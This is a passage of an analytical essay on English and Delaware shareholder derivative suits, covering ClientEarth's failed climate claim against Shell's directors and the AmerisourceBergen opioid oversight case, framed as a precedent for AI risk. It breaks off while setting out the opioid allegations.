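# Climate and Opioid Suits Against Company Directors as Precedent for Catastrophic AI Risk

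## Shareholder suits on a company's behalf

Shareholders have sometimes sued company directors over business choices that endangered the public. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court in London for permission to sue the oil company's directors over their climate strategy, and the judge refused at the first stage. In Delaware, whose company law governs many US corporations, a county retirement fund and a union health plan sued directors and officers of the drug wholesaler AmerisourceBergen over its distribution of opioids. A trial judge dismissed that suit, the state's highest court revived it in December 2023, and the parties settled in 2025 for $111.25 million. Both suits raise the question of whether a court will overrule directors whose choices put the public in danger. The answer depends a good deal on the unusual kind of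 lawsuit the shareholders used, which is brought on the company's behalf.

### Who owns the claim

In law, a company is a separate person from its shareholders, so if its directors mismanage it, the company is the injured party and has the right to sue them. Hayleigh Southgate, an associate at the law firm Russell-Cooke, writes that in England directors owe their duties to the company, not to shareholders or other stakeholders, and that the company can sue a director who breaches them. ClientEarth accepted this, and argued that Shell had a claim against its own directors and that somebody ought to bring it.

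Normally the board decides whether to bring such a claim. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business and affairs under the board's management, and those affairs include its legal claims. A lawsuit costs money and may fail, so someone has to judge whether it is worth bringing. The same is true in England, where the judge in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, Trower (2023), counted it among the most basic principles of company law that the company, acting through its proper organs, decides whether to pursue a claim, and that individual shareholders do not. Lawyers associate this principle with the rule in *Foss v Harbottle* (1843). Without such a rule, anyone with a single share could commit the company to a lawsuit that the other shareholders did not want and would be paying for.

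But the board may consist of the people who did the wrong, and directors are unlikely to sue themselves. Both legal systems therefore allow an exception, the derivative claim, in which a shareholder sues in the company's name over a wrong done to the company, usually by its directors. Parliament put the English version into statute in 2006. The Solicitor-General at the time presented the new procedure as clear and accessible. Trower agreed that it was meant to be accessible, but saw nothing in the legislation to suggest that Parliament wanted shareholders to use it except in restricted circumstances.

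Since the right belongs to the company, so does the money. If the directors lose or settle, they or their insurers pay the company, and the shareholder who sued gains only through whatever the payment does for the value of its shares. For a small holder that is close to nothing. Trower recorded that some of ClientEarth's supporters held 12.2 million Shell shares, about 0.17% of the total, which implies roughly 7.2 billion shares in all. Had the directors paid Shell £1 billion, ClientEarth's 27 shares would have represented less than £4 of it. (ClientEarth was not in fact asking for money. It wanted a declaration that the directors had breached their duties and an order about Shell's strategy.)

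A Delaware court can award reasonable fees to lawyers who bring a derivative claim, and the sums in shareholder litigation can be large. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), Facebook paid shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million in a dispute over its share structure, on top of more than $20 million for its own defence. That case was a class action, in which shareholders sue over their own rights, but the prospect of fees gives lawyers a similar incentive to bring derivative claims. This incentive probably explains some of judges' wariness of these suits.

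### What directors owe the company

A shareholder who sues on a company's behalf has to show that its directors broke a duty. Delaware directors owe two overarching duties, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves of the material facts before deciding and to act prudently; a breach takes gross negligence, well beyond an ordinary mistake. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest ahead of their own and to act in good faith. *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court decision that revived the AmerisourceBergen suit, quotes an earlier ruling that directors breach the duty of loyalty when they consciously disregard a known duty to act. The plaintiffs brought two claims based on this idea. Their oversight claim alleged that directors in bad faith ignored warnings of illegality, and their Massey claim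 alleged that directors knowingly had the company seek profit by breaking the law.

The difference between care and loyalty matters because Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law allows a company to write into its charter that directors will not personally pay damages for breaches of the duty of care. The exemption cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. Facebook's charter contains such a clause. If a charter has this clause, shareholders who can show only that directors were grossly careless cannot recover damages from them, whether the carelessness concerned a share issue or a danger to the public.

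Under English law, section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires each director to act in the way he or she honestly believes will best promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members (the shareholders) as a whole. In doing so, the director must have regard to matters including the long-term consequences of a decision, the interests of employees, and the impact of the company's operations on the community and the environment. The Act's official notes call this approach "enlightened shareholder value".

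Section 172 protects the community less than its list of factors suggests. Directors must have regard to the community and the environment, but the goal is to benefit the members, and the directors do the weighing. The test is also subjective. As Trower explained, a director who honestly believes that a course of action is good for the company does not breach section 172, even if the belief is unreasonable and mistaken. Irrational conduct can be evidence that the belief was not honest, but it is not by itself a breach of that section.

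Section 174 sets out the English duty of care. Judges measure a director against a reasonably diligent person doing the same job, and also against any further knowledge and skill the director actually has. The statute permits derivative claims for negligence, so carelessness can be grounds for a suit in England when it often is not in Delaware. The difference is smaller in practice, because English judges ask whether a decision fell outside the range reasonably available to the directors at the time, and that range is wide for questions of business strategy.

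### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges presume that directors decided in good faith, with due care and in the company's interest. Unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, a judge may examine how the board reached its decision, whether it informed itself and whether a director stood to profit, but not whether the decision was wise.

English judges have no rule of that name but show much the same restraint. Trower quoted Lord Wilberforce, who wrote in a 1974 case that there is "no appeal on merits from management decisions to courts of law", provided the managers reached the decision honestly and within their powers.

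The usual defence of this restraint is that judges lack the knowledge to run a business, and that directors would stop taking the risks shareholders want if they had to answer in court for every bad outcome. The second argument is weaker when the risk falls on other people. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies and lose no more than they put in, whereas someone living downstream of a chemical plant has not agreed to the risk and may lose much more. But the presumption does not depend on who bears the risk. A board that studies a danger to the public, takes advice and goes ahead for profit has, on the face of it, made a business judgment like any other, provided the company acts lawfully.

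### The two preliminary tests

Even a shareholder with decent evidence of a breach must first get a judge to let the suit go ahead, and the two systems do this differently.

A shareholder who sues on a company's behalf in England needs the court's permission. *ClientEarth v Shell plc & Ors*, a note from Erskine Chambers, whose barristers acted for Shell, describes the two stages of the procedure. First, a judge reads the claimant's papers and decides whether they show a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would justify permission if the company gave no answer. The company is not yet a party, though Shell sent in a long written submission anyway and the judge took it into account. A claimant who fails on the papers has seven days to ask for a hearing at which the judge reconsiders. The company and its directors join the case only if the application passes this first stage, and the court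 then holds a full hearing on permission.

At that hearing the judge must refuse if a person acting in accordance with section 172 would not continue the claim, or if the company has authorised or ratified what the directors did. Otherwise the judge weighs factors including the claimant's good faith, the importance a dutiful director would attach to the claim, any decision by the company not to pursue it, and whether the shareholder could sue in their own right. The judge must also pay particular attention to the views of shareholders who have no personal interest in the matter.

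Trower made the first stage more demanding than ClientEarth had hoped. He held that the factors for the full hearing also count at the first stage, and that a judge should take the claimant's evidence at its "reasonable highest" but need not accept it uncritically. He also adopted an earlier judge's view that a prima facie case is harder to show than a seriously arguable one.

A Delaware shareholder can sue on the company's behalf without applying for permission, but Rule 23.1 of the Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, requires the shareholder to state in detail either what they did to get the board to act or why asking would have been pointless. The request to the board is called a demand. Boards often refuse demands, and a refusal is itself a business judgment, so plaintiffs tend to plead demand futility, meaning that the board could not have judged the request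 impartially.

In the Facebook case, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted a single test for whether a shareholder may sue without first asking the board. The judge asks whether each director in office when the suit began gained a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability. If the answer to any of these is yes for at least half of the board, no impartial majority remains and the shareholder may sue without asking. The shareholder must allege specific facts, not just general suspicion. According to *Chancery dismisses derivative action based on plaintiffs failure to allege particularized facts* (2024), the Court of Chancery dismissed *Harrison Metal Capital III v. Mathe* in March 2024 because the shareholder had not alleged such facts.

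In the Facebook litigation, this test ended a claim before any trial on how careful the board had been. In 2016 the board approved a change to the company's shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Shareholders sued, Facebook dropped the plan, and a pension fund then brought a derivative claim to recover from the directors what the episode had cost the company. The fund argued, among other things, that the board had approved the plan without informing itself properly. Because of the clause in Facebook's charter, the directors would have paid nothing even if that were true, so that allegation gave them no personal reason to refuse a demand. The fund also failed to show that enough of them were beholden to Zuckerberg.

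If a Delaware company's charter has the usual clause protecting directors from damages for carelessness, a shareholder suing over danger to the public cannot win damages from them by alleging carelessness alone. That allegation also does not excuse the shareholder from first asking the board to sue. The shareholder has to allege something worse, which for most dangerous business decisions means bad faith or a knowing breach of law.

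The two tests serve somewhat different purposes. English lawyers describe the first stage as a filter for "unmeritorious" or "clearly undeserving" cases, though Trower warned that this shorthand can obscure the claimant's burden of producing evidence. In Delaware the main concern is the board's authority. The law firm Day Pitney, quoting the Facebook opinion, says the demand requirement is meant to make shareholders exhaust their remedies inside the company, guard against strike suits (brought for their nuisance value in the hope of a quick settlement), and give the company a chance to correct the problem or control the litigation itself.

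An English judge mainly asks whether a loyal director would think the claim worth pursuing, while a Delaware judge asks whether the directors are fit to make that decision. The Delaware test can be easier for a plaintiff to meet. If the complaint contains specific facts suggesting that most of the board knowingly let the company break the law, the directors' own exposure to liability disqualifies them from deciding. At this stage a Delaware judge also draws reasonable inferences from those facts in the plaintiff's favour, whereas Trower felt free to evaluate ClientEarth's evidence critically.

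### Why shareholders sue when victims can

People harmed by a company can sue it for their own injuries without any of these procedures. Opioid suits of this kind led AmerisourceBergen to take on more than $6 billion of liability in a 2021 settlement. But these plaintiffs have to prove their case against the company, and they can lose. A city and a county in West Virginia sued AmerisourceBergen and other distributors, accusing them of fuelling the epidemic there. They lost after a two-month trial in which the federal judge found that the company had complied with the drug laws.

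When such claims succeed, the company pays, and the cost falls on its shareholders, while the directors who made the decisions may pay nothing. Pension funds that have held the stock for years as the company lost billions bring derivative claims to move some of that loss onto the people who were in charge. Delaware law also favours long-term holders, since the plaintiff must have owned shares at the time of the conduct at issue. FindLaw's *Stockholder's derivative action; allegation of stock ownership* reproduces this requirement from the state's code. The two AmerisourceBergen plaintiffs said they had been shareholders since 2007 and 2010.

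Campaigners such as ClientEarth, which wanted Shell to change course before more damage occurred, sue to change a company's conduct rather than to recover a loss. Groups that don't sue as shareholders occasionally win orders of this kind. In 2021 the environmental group Milieudefensie persuaded a Dutch court of first instance to order Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% by 2030. The derivative claim gave ClientEarth another route. It could apply with only a few shares and without showing any injury of its own, and its claim was against the directors, who set the strategy.

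This route is risky for campaigners under English law, because good faith is one of the factors a court considers when deciding whether to let a shareholder's claim proceed. Trower held that a shareholder who would not have sued but for its own policy agenda is not acting in good faith, even if it sincerely believes the claim would benefit the company. A pension fund that sues to recover the company's money does not have that problem.

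## Deference to directors: the English climate suit against Shell

ClientEarth filed its claim in the High Court on 9 February 2023, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *ClientEarth Ordered to Pay Shell's Costs After Dismissal of Derivative Claim* (2023). The claim named all eleven of Shell's directors. The Law Gazette, a journal for solicitors, described it as the first attempt under the 2006 Act to hold directors personally responsible for a company's environmental strategy.

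Because the claim belonged to Shell, ClientEarth had to show that the directors' handling of climate change was damaging the company, not just that Shell's emissions were damaging the climate.

### Climate change as a risk to the company

ClientEarth's case was therefore financial. As governments cut emissions and customers switch to other energy, demand for oil and gas should fall, and a company that has kept investing in new fields will own assets that are no longer profitable, known as stranded assets. Paul Benson, a senior lawyer at ClientEarth, set this out in a long witness statement. He relied partly on Shell's own documents, in which the directors had named lower demand and thinner margins for oil and gas as the main climate-related financial risk. He acknowledged that Shell's auditors rated the danger of stranded reserves as low.

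In paragraph 45 of his July judgment, Trower found a prima facie case that Shell faces material and foreseeable risks from climate change, and Shell did not dispute this in broad terms. The parties disagreed about what the directors had done in response.

In April 2021 the board published an energy transition strategy that aimed to make Shell a net-zero business by 2050, counting all three scopes of emissions. Scope 1 is what Shell emits directly, for instance when it produces oil. Scope 2 comes from generating the energy it uses. Scope 3 is what customers emit when they burn Shell's products, which for an oil company is the great majority of the total. For 2030, Shell promised to halve its Scope 1 and 2 emissions, but it promised only a 20% cut in the carbon intensity of the products it sold, meaning emissions per unit of energy. A company can lower its carbon intensity by selling more electricity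 alongside the same amount of oil, without reducing its total emissions.

ClientEarth alleged three breaches of duty:

- **Targets.** Shell had no absolute target for Scope 3 emissions at any date before 2050, and ClientEarth argued that the intensity targets did not make up for this.
- **Strategy.** The directors had no reasonable basis for expecting to reach net zero. Benson listed 27 large oil and gas projects already under construction, holding 2.48 billion barrels, and further discoveries of just under 6.1 billion barrels that Shell might develop. He criticised its reliance on carbon capture and on carbon credits, and pointed out that renewables and related businesses took only 12% to 14% of capital spending.
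- **The Dutch order.** The directors had no plan for complying in time with the 2021 order to cut Shell's net emissions by 45% by 2030.

### Permission, first on paper and then in court

To take these allegations to trial, ClientEarth needed permission under sections 260 to 264 of the Companies Act. Section 260 confines derivative claims to negligence, default, breach of duty or breach of trust by a director. Section 261 imposes the permission requirement, and section 263 contains the grounds for refusal and the factors to weigh. (Sections 262 and 264 let a shareholder take over a claim that the company or another shareholder has already begun, and neither mattered here.)

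In *Iesini v Westrip Holdings*, an earlier case on which Trower relied heavily, Mr Justice Lewison said that the claimant's evidence must make a prima facie case that the company has a good claim and that the claim arises from a director's default or breach of duty. Trower mentioned another judge's remark that this hurdle was "not a high one", but stressed that a court must dismiss an application that fails to clear it.

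Much then depended on how generously Trower read the evidence. ClientEarth agreed with Shell that the evidence should be taken at its "reasonable highest", a phrase from another High Court judgment of 2023, so he did not have to assume that all ClientEarth's allegations were true. This let him give little weight to opinions from someone without the relevant expertise, and check a Dutch lawyer's account of the Dutch ruling against the ruling itself.

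Shell sent in an uninvited written submission, signed by four barristers, on 17 March. Trower refused permission without a hearing on 12 May. ClientEarth then used its right to a hearing, and on 12 July it challenged several of his conclusions. On 24 July he refused permission again and dismissed the claim, in a judgment that repeats much of the first and deals with the new arguments.

### Six duties and a net-zero target

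ClientEarth built its case on the two statutory duties, to promote the success of the company and to take reasonable care. It also pleaded six more specific duties, which it called "necessary incidents" of the statutory ones for a company such as Shell. On this view the directors had to:

1. base their judgments about climate risk on a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion;
2. give climate risk appropriate weight;
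3. take reasonable measures to protect Shell's long-term profits and resilience as the world moves towards limiting warming to 1.5°C, a goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement;
4. adopt strategies that were reasonably likely to meet Shell's own climate targets;
5. keep those strategies within the reasonable control of present and future directors;
6. make sure that Shell took reasonable steps to comply with its legal obligations.

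Most of these sound like things a sensible board would do anyway. Shell objected that they were too vague to bind a director personally, that they took away the directors' freedom to decide how much weight each factor in section 172 deserves, and that they replaced a test of honest belief with outside requirements. Trower agreed with all three objections (paragraphs 25 to 28).

By the July hearing, ClientEarth had stopped arguing that every company like Shell owed such duties. It now argued that the specific duties followed logically from the directors' own decision that reaching net zero by 2050 would best promote the company's success. On this argument, even if a court should not choose Shell's strategy, it could make the directors properly carry out the one they had chosen.

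This argument is cleverer because it seems to avoid disputing what the company's goals should be. Shell replied that if judges should let directors choose the strategy, they should also let them decide how to implement it. Trower accepted this. At paragraph 32 he said that adopting a climate strategy could not change the nature of the directors' underlying duties, or give climate risk priority over everything else they had to manage. On this reasoning, a published commitment, whether a net-zero target or an AI developer's safety framework, remains a business decision that directors may carry out, revise or balance against other aims as they honestly and reasonably think best.

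Lord Justice Newey, who considered ClientEarth's application to appeal, agreed that the six duties did not exist as such. In his view, directors have no separate "duty to accord appropriate weight to climate risk", but a court can ask whether they breached the ordinary duty of care by unreasonably failing to give it appropriate weight. A board that disregarded a scientific consensus would not breach a special duty to follow it, but the disregard could be evidence of carelessness.

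### Honest belief, expert evidence and competing risks

With the special duties gone, ClientEarth had to prove a breach of section 172 or section 174 in the ordinary way.

Whether a director has breached section 172 depends on what the director honestly believed. ClientEarth's barristers tried to avoid this test by telling the judge, "If we can prove irrationality, we can establish breach." Trower rejected that argument at paragraph 30, because irrationality is at most evidence of bad faith. Newey noted that ClientEarth's formal statement of its claim did not appear to allege that the directors had acted against what they themselves thought was good for Shell, so it had no workable case under section 172. As an outsider without access to board papers, ClientEarth had little basis for such an allegation.

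ClientEarth also undermined this part of its case by accepting that the directors had climate policies and targets, which it complained were manifestly unreasonable. At paragraph 65, Trower pointed out that directors who have set targets have evidently considered the matter, which is what section 172 requires of them on the environment. A board that had never discussed climate change would have been more exposed to this argument.

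On the remaining issue, the duty of care, ClientEarth needed a prima facie case that the directors had no basis on which they could reasonably have thought their actions were in Shell's interests (paragraph 38). It relied on Benson's statement. Benson disclaimed expertise in climate science, macroeconomics, oil and gas price forecasting, accounting and carbon markets, and said that he was setting out facts and ClientEarth's assertions. But much of the statement was opinion, gathered from bodies such as the International Energy Agency and the think tank Carbon Tracker. Trower held that ClientEarth could not turn other people's opinions into facts by having a lawyer collect them, even if many governments and investors shared them (paragraphs 59 to 61).

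Trower went further and said that a case of this kind needed expert evidence from the start. ClientEarth was accusing eleven directors of a decision so unreasonable that no competent board could have made it. He compared the directors to professionals, against whom a court will sometimes strike out a negligence claim that no expert supports (paragraphs 62 and 63).

The judge next found, at paragraph 64, no prima facie case that there was a universally accepted method by which Shell could reach its targets. Benson had already accepted that there was no single agreed way of judging whether a company's plans fit the Paris Agreement. If reputable people disagree about how an oil company should get to net zero, it is difficult to say that every reasonable board would have rejected Shell's route. The finding was about the evidence before the judge. ClientEarth had not called an expert, who might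 have narrowed the range of defensible plans, so the finding was hard to answer.

Trower's most general reason, in paragraphs 66 to 68, probably matters most for later cases. ClientEarth had written at length about climate risk but hardly at all about anything else. Directors of a company like Shell have to weigh that risk against many others, and ClientEarth had not explained how they had weighed them wrongly. He called this balancing "a classic management decision" that courts are poorly equipped to second-guess.

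A claimant could in principle meet this objection by showing what considerations the directors weighed and why no reasonable person would have balanced them as they did. But the best evidence of that is in board minutes and internal advice, which an outside shareholder rarely sees. The court's reasoning also does not depend on how serious the danger is, and Trower was willing to assume a material and foreseeable risk. The size of a risk might make some responses to it unreasonable, but the claimant would still have to prove that the directors' response was unreasonable.

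### A foreign court's order

The allegation about the Dutch order was of a different kind because it concerned a legal obligation. ClientEarth argued that a director who knows of a court order against the company must take reasonable steps to make sure the company obeys it.

Trower found no such duty in English law, at least none that directors owe to the company apart from the general duties in the Act (paragraphs 34 to 36). ClientEarth's main authority, a case involving the government of Tuvalu, concerned directors' liability for contempt of court, which is a matter between the director and the court. Shell is an English company, so English law governs the duties its directors owe it. Even if Dutch law had required the directors to secure compliance, an English judge would ask only whether their response to the order breached a duty under English law.

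This does not free directors to ignore foreign courts. If a board defied an order and the company suffered penalties, a shareholder could still argue that the directors had been careless, or had not honestly thought the defiance good for the company. ClientEarth's evidence did not support such a claim. It submitted a letter from a Dutch law professor, Antonius van Mierlo, who wrote that Shell was immediately obliged to start taking measures and that Milieudefensie, which had won the order, could ask a court to enforce it. The letter did not meet the English rules for expert reports, and it left out a passage in which the Dutch judges gave Shell "total freedom" in how to comply. ClientEarth said that the judge should have accepted what the professor wrote. Trower replied that he was entitled to read the Dutch judgment because the professor had referred to it (paragraph 76). He also thought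 that remarks by Shell's former chief executive came nowhere near showing that the directors had no real intention of complying.

### ClientEarth's motive and the other shareholders

Trower also had to ask whether a person trying to promote the company's success would continue the claim. He imagined an independent director deciding whether Shell should sue its entire board on this evidence, and concluded at paragraph 84 that such a director would certainly decline. That was enough to settle the application, but he also considered ClientEarth's motive and the views of Shell's other shareholders.

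Trower did not doubt that ClientEarth sincerely believed the suit would be good for Shell. But ClientEarth held only 27 shares and was bringing a very large and expensive claim, and from that disproportion he drew "a very clear inference" that its real interest lay elsewhere (paragraph 93). ClientEarth had not produced enough evidence to rebut this. The shareholders in *Iesini* had passed the same test because their dominant purpose was to benefit the company. Newey agreed with Trower and found it hard to imagine that a charity with ClientEarth's objects held the shares as an investment.

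The inference about ClientEarth seems fair. An institution with a large holding would be less open to that inference, but it would still need expert evidence and an explanation of how the directors had misjudged the balance.

Some institutions did support the claim, but none of them brought it. Trower set the supporters' 12.2 million shares, together with another 12.5 million whose owners said that their position was aligned with ClientEarth's arguments, against the votes at Shell's annual meetings:

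| Annual meeting | Votes for the board's climate strategy, or its progress report | Votes for resolutions from the activist group Follow This |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 88.4% | 30.47% |
| May 2022 | 80% | 20.29% |

The board won a similar level of support in 2023. Trower took the Follow This votes as a sign that a sizeable minority wanted more information about the strategy, but not as support for suing the directors. That is a reasonable reading, though shareholders never voted on a lawsuit at the meetings, and a shareholder might vote for a strategy without wanting to protect directors who had formed it carelessly.

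The votes were also relevant to the remedy. Besides the injunction, which Trower thought too vague to enforce, ClientEarth wanted a formal declaration that the directors had breached their duties. He could see no legal purpose in this, and said that shareholders who wanted to express a view of the directors' conduct should do so by voting at a general meeting (paragraph 83).

### Costs and the attempted appeal

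In English litigation the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs. In the first stage of a derivative claim, however, a company that takes part without being invited does not normally recover its costs. Shell asked for its costs anyway, which the Law Gazette expected to run well into seven figures. ClientEarth replied that a costs order would be unprecedented and would discourage anyone from pursuing the directors of large, wealthy companies.

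On 31 August 2023 Trower ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's costs. He considered the case far from the norm because it was bound to attract publicity, and even a finding of a prima facie case would have hurt Shell. ClientEarth had accused all the directors without distinction, over future strategy rather than specific wrongdoing with a measurable loss. It also held very few shares and had little support for its decision to sue. A full permission hearing would have been unusually expensive.

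Most of these features would recur if another campaigner sued over a large company's strategy, so ClientEarth's worry about deterrence had some basis. Trower noted that a claimant can ask the court to cap the costs and, once past the first stage, to order the company to cover them. But ClientEarth had not applied for a cap, and an order that the company cover the costs does not help a claimant who fails at the first stage.

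Trower refused permission to appeal, so ClientEarth applied to the Court of Appeal. Newey also refused permission on 14 November 2023, deciding on the papers without a hearing. He thought an appeal had no real prospect of success on any ground, including costs, and his decision was final under the court's rules. The Court of Appeal therefore never heard full argument on the case. Trower's judgment is the main authority, and as a High Court ruling it is persuasive but not strictly binding on other judges of that court.

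### Two complaints about the procedure

ClientEarth's complaints about the way it lost have some force.

ClientEarth told Trower that it was unreasonable to expect expert evidence at the prima facie stage, and told the Court of Appeal that he had created a procedural barrier. In an English case, the parties hand over their relevant documents later, at disclosure, so an expert at this stage has to work without the board's papers. Given the fields that Benson listed, ClientEarth might also have needed several experts before it knew whether it could sue.

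Newey answered that Trower had not laid down a rule for every case, and had asked for an expert here because the accusation was so serious. Another answer is that ClientEarth itself had said Shell's lack of openness did not affect its case, because the flaws in the strategy were apparent from what the company had already published. If so, an expert could have assessed the published strategy and explained why no reasonable board would adopt it. The complaint is stronger when a claimant alleges bad faith, because the proof probably lies in internal documents, but ClientEarth made no such allegation.

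ClientEarth also objected that the judge was doing the work of the full hearing at a stage meant to weed out hopeless cases. It had argued that the detailed permission factors belonged to the full hearing, and that Shell contradicted itself by calling the claim weak enough to dismiss at once while saying that the court needed Shell's help to see this. Trower's costs judgment lends the objection some support, since he wrote there that, without Shell's submissions, he could not rule out that he would have ordered a full hearing.

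The judge defended his approach on the ground that the filter exists to protect the company. He reasoned that Shell and its directors should not be put to the expense of a contested application unless there was a prima facie case for permission, and that he could hardly judge that without considering the factors on which permission depends. He also maintained that Shell had only made arguments about ClientEarth's evidence and had not introduced its own. On costs, he thought he would probably have invited Shell to take part anyway, given the nature of the case.

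The defence is convincing about the result but less so about the procedure. Nothing in Trower's reasons suggests that ClientEarth would have won permission at a full hearing on the same evidence. But if a judge needed four barristers' help to be sure that the claim should fail at the first stage, it was not the obviously hopeless kind that the filter is supposed to catch. ClientEarth also had to answer the company's arguments without the cost protection that the rules normally give, which few claimants of its size could afford to do twice.

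### The Dutch case from 2021 to 2026

The Dutch order that ClientEarth relied on did not last. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, began that case in 2018 with six other organisations (Milieudefensie 2026). They sued Shell itself under Dutch civil law to protect people threatened by climate change, so the judges did not have to ask whether the directors had served Shell's shareholders. The claimants relied on an unwritten standard of care, interpreted in light of human rights. In May 2021 the Hague District Court ordered the 45% cut from 2019 levels, covering all three scopes of emissions across the Shell group. The order took effect immediately despite Shell's appeal, and Shell did not ask for it to be suspended.

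In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the 45% order and rejected all of Milieudefensie's claims. The judges accepted that Shell has its own responsibility to reduce emissions. But Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak* reports that they could not set a percentage because they found too little agreement in climate science on the figure an individual company should meet. If ClientEarth had won in London and Shell's directors had sold or closed oil fields to meet the 45% target, they would have been following an order that no longer stands, although it legally bound Shell at the time.

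The Dutch appeal judges and Trower applied different laws, but both accepted that the danger was real and ruled against the claimants because experts had not agreed on what one company must do about it. Milieudefensie argues that disagreement over the exact figure should not defeat the claim. Its lawyer Roger Cox says the science supports a range and a judge can choose a percentage within it, as Dutch courts did when the campaign group Urgenda won its climate case against the Dutch state. That argument might work for an obligation to cut emissions, but it would not have helped ClientEarth much, because when reasonable directors could choose anywhere within a range, English law leaves the choice to them.

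Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. That court does not decide the facts again. According to Shell's Dutch website, it will consider whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and gave sufficient reasons. Milieudefensie argued that the same broad legal standard governs both whether a company has a duty and what that duty requires, and that the appeal court switched to a narrower standard when it reached the percentage for emissions cuts. Shell argues that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company's emissions, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026).

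The 2024 ruling also encouraged a second suit. The appeal judges had remarked, in a passage that did not affect the result, that investing in new oil and gas fields might conflict with a company's unwritten duties under Dutch law. In the spring of 2026 Milieudefensie asked the Amsterdam District Court to stop Shell from producing oil and gas in any field it decided to develop after 1 January 2022, and from selling such fields. Shell was by then based in Britain, so the court must first decide whether it can hear the case. Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026), in *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, warn that if the court accepts Milieudefensie's reasoning, campaigners could bring climate claims in the Netherlands against companies from anywhere in the world.

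In the first case, the parties exchanged their last written submissions after the May hearing, and the next step is an opinion from the Supreme Court's independent adviser, the Advocate General. John Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026), published on a website critical of Shell, described the case as still pending on 13 October 2026. Roessingh and colleagues expect the Advocate General's opinion by early 2027 and a judgment in the second or third quarter of that year.

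## Knowing violation of law: the opioid suit against AmerisourceBergen

Two shareholders of AmerisourceBergen accused its directors of knowingly letting the company break federal drug law. Delaware judges treat that accusation very differently from a claim like ClientEarth's, that Shell's directors mismanaged a lawful business. Neither the business judgment rule nor a charter clause waiving damages protects a director who knowingly causes a company to break the law, even if the board prepared the decision carefully.

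The shareholders sued nine directors on 30 December 2021, including Steven Collis, the chairman and chief executive. They also sued Chris Zimmerman, an executive whose department worked to keep the company's drugs out of illegal channels. They framed their case as both an oversight claim and a Massey claim.

### The oversight claim

Lawyers usually call an oversight claim a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders said the directors should have caught the practice. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up reporting systems that give senior managers and the board timely and accurate information about legal compliance as well as business results.

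Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the state's Supreme Court turned this answer into a test. Directors are liable for failed oversight if they did one of two things:

- they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls; or
- they set up a system and then consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention.

In either case, the shareholder must also show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. A board is not liable for installing a poor system through inattention or bad advice. The directors in *Stone* won because their bank, AmSouth, had a reporting system and nothing had warned them that it was failing. The bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties for not reporting suspicious transactions to the authorities.

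AmerisourceBergen also had a legal duty to report suspicious dealings and a system for reporting them. Its shareholders therefore had to show that warnings, which lawyers call red flags, had reached the directors and that the directors had deliberately done nothing. The shareholders in *Stone* could not show this. Directors seldom record a decision to ignore the law, so judges have to infer what the directors knew from what they were told and what they did next.

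### The Massey claim

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had a long record of safety violations, and its shareholders alleged that managers had deliberately put coal production ahead of mine-safety law. In 2011 the shareholders asked Leo Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, to halt Massey's sale to a competitor. He refused, but he took their claim against the directors seriously and wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers."

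Unlike an oversight claim, which alleges that directors ignored what they learned, a Massey claim alleges that they chose to break the law to make money. Under Strine's principle, directors cannot defend that choice by showing that the profits exceeded the fines.

Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in the AmerisourceBergen appeal, Justice Gary Traynor said in a footnote that the court fully endorsed Strine's statement that a director cannot be loyal to a corporation while knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law. In the same footnote, he declined to treat Massey as a claim independent of Caremark. He used the name Massey only because the trial judge had, and he treated both of the shareholders' theories as claims of failed oversight.

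The difference may not matter much in practice, because either way a shareholder must prove knowledge and the breach is one of loyalty. It could matter if a board had a good reporting system, read the reports and approved an illegal plan anyway, because nobody could say that board had failed to monitor. But a shareholder would still have an argument, because Traynor also cited an earlier decision, in a case about the Walt Disney Company, that said a director who acts with intent to violate the law breaches the duty of loyalty.

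### What the shareholders alleged

The following facts are allegations from the shareholders' complaint, as the Delaware Supreme Court summarised them. No trial tested them.

The federal Controlled Substances Act and its regulations require a drug wholesaler to run a system that identifies suspicious orders, meaning those of unusual size or frequency or those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The wholesaler must report these orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and must not ship one until it has checked that the drugs are unlikely to end up in illegal use. AmerisourceBergen delivered to most of its customers every day, so it could see how many opioids each pharmacy was receiving.

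In 2007 the DEA suspended the licence of an AmerisourceBergen distribution centre in Florida, alleging that it lacked proper controls over hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller. The company settled by promising a stronger monitoring programme, and got the licence back two months later.

In the same year it agreed to buy Bellco, a distributor that sold mainly opioids and other controlled substances to independent pharmacies around New York. Bellco was also in trouble with the DEA, which AmerisourceBergen used to negotiate the price down from $235 million to $190 million. The shareholders alleged that the purchase was part of a board-approved strategy to sell more to independent pharmacies, although the company knew these pharmacies played an outsized part in opioid diversion. Sales to them rose 11.7% between July 2010 and March 2011. In 2012 the board and managers discussed a "light touch" franchise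 model that would make it easy for independent pharmacies to sign up.

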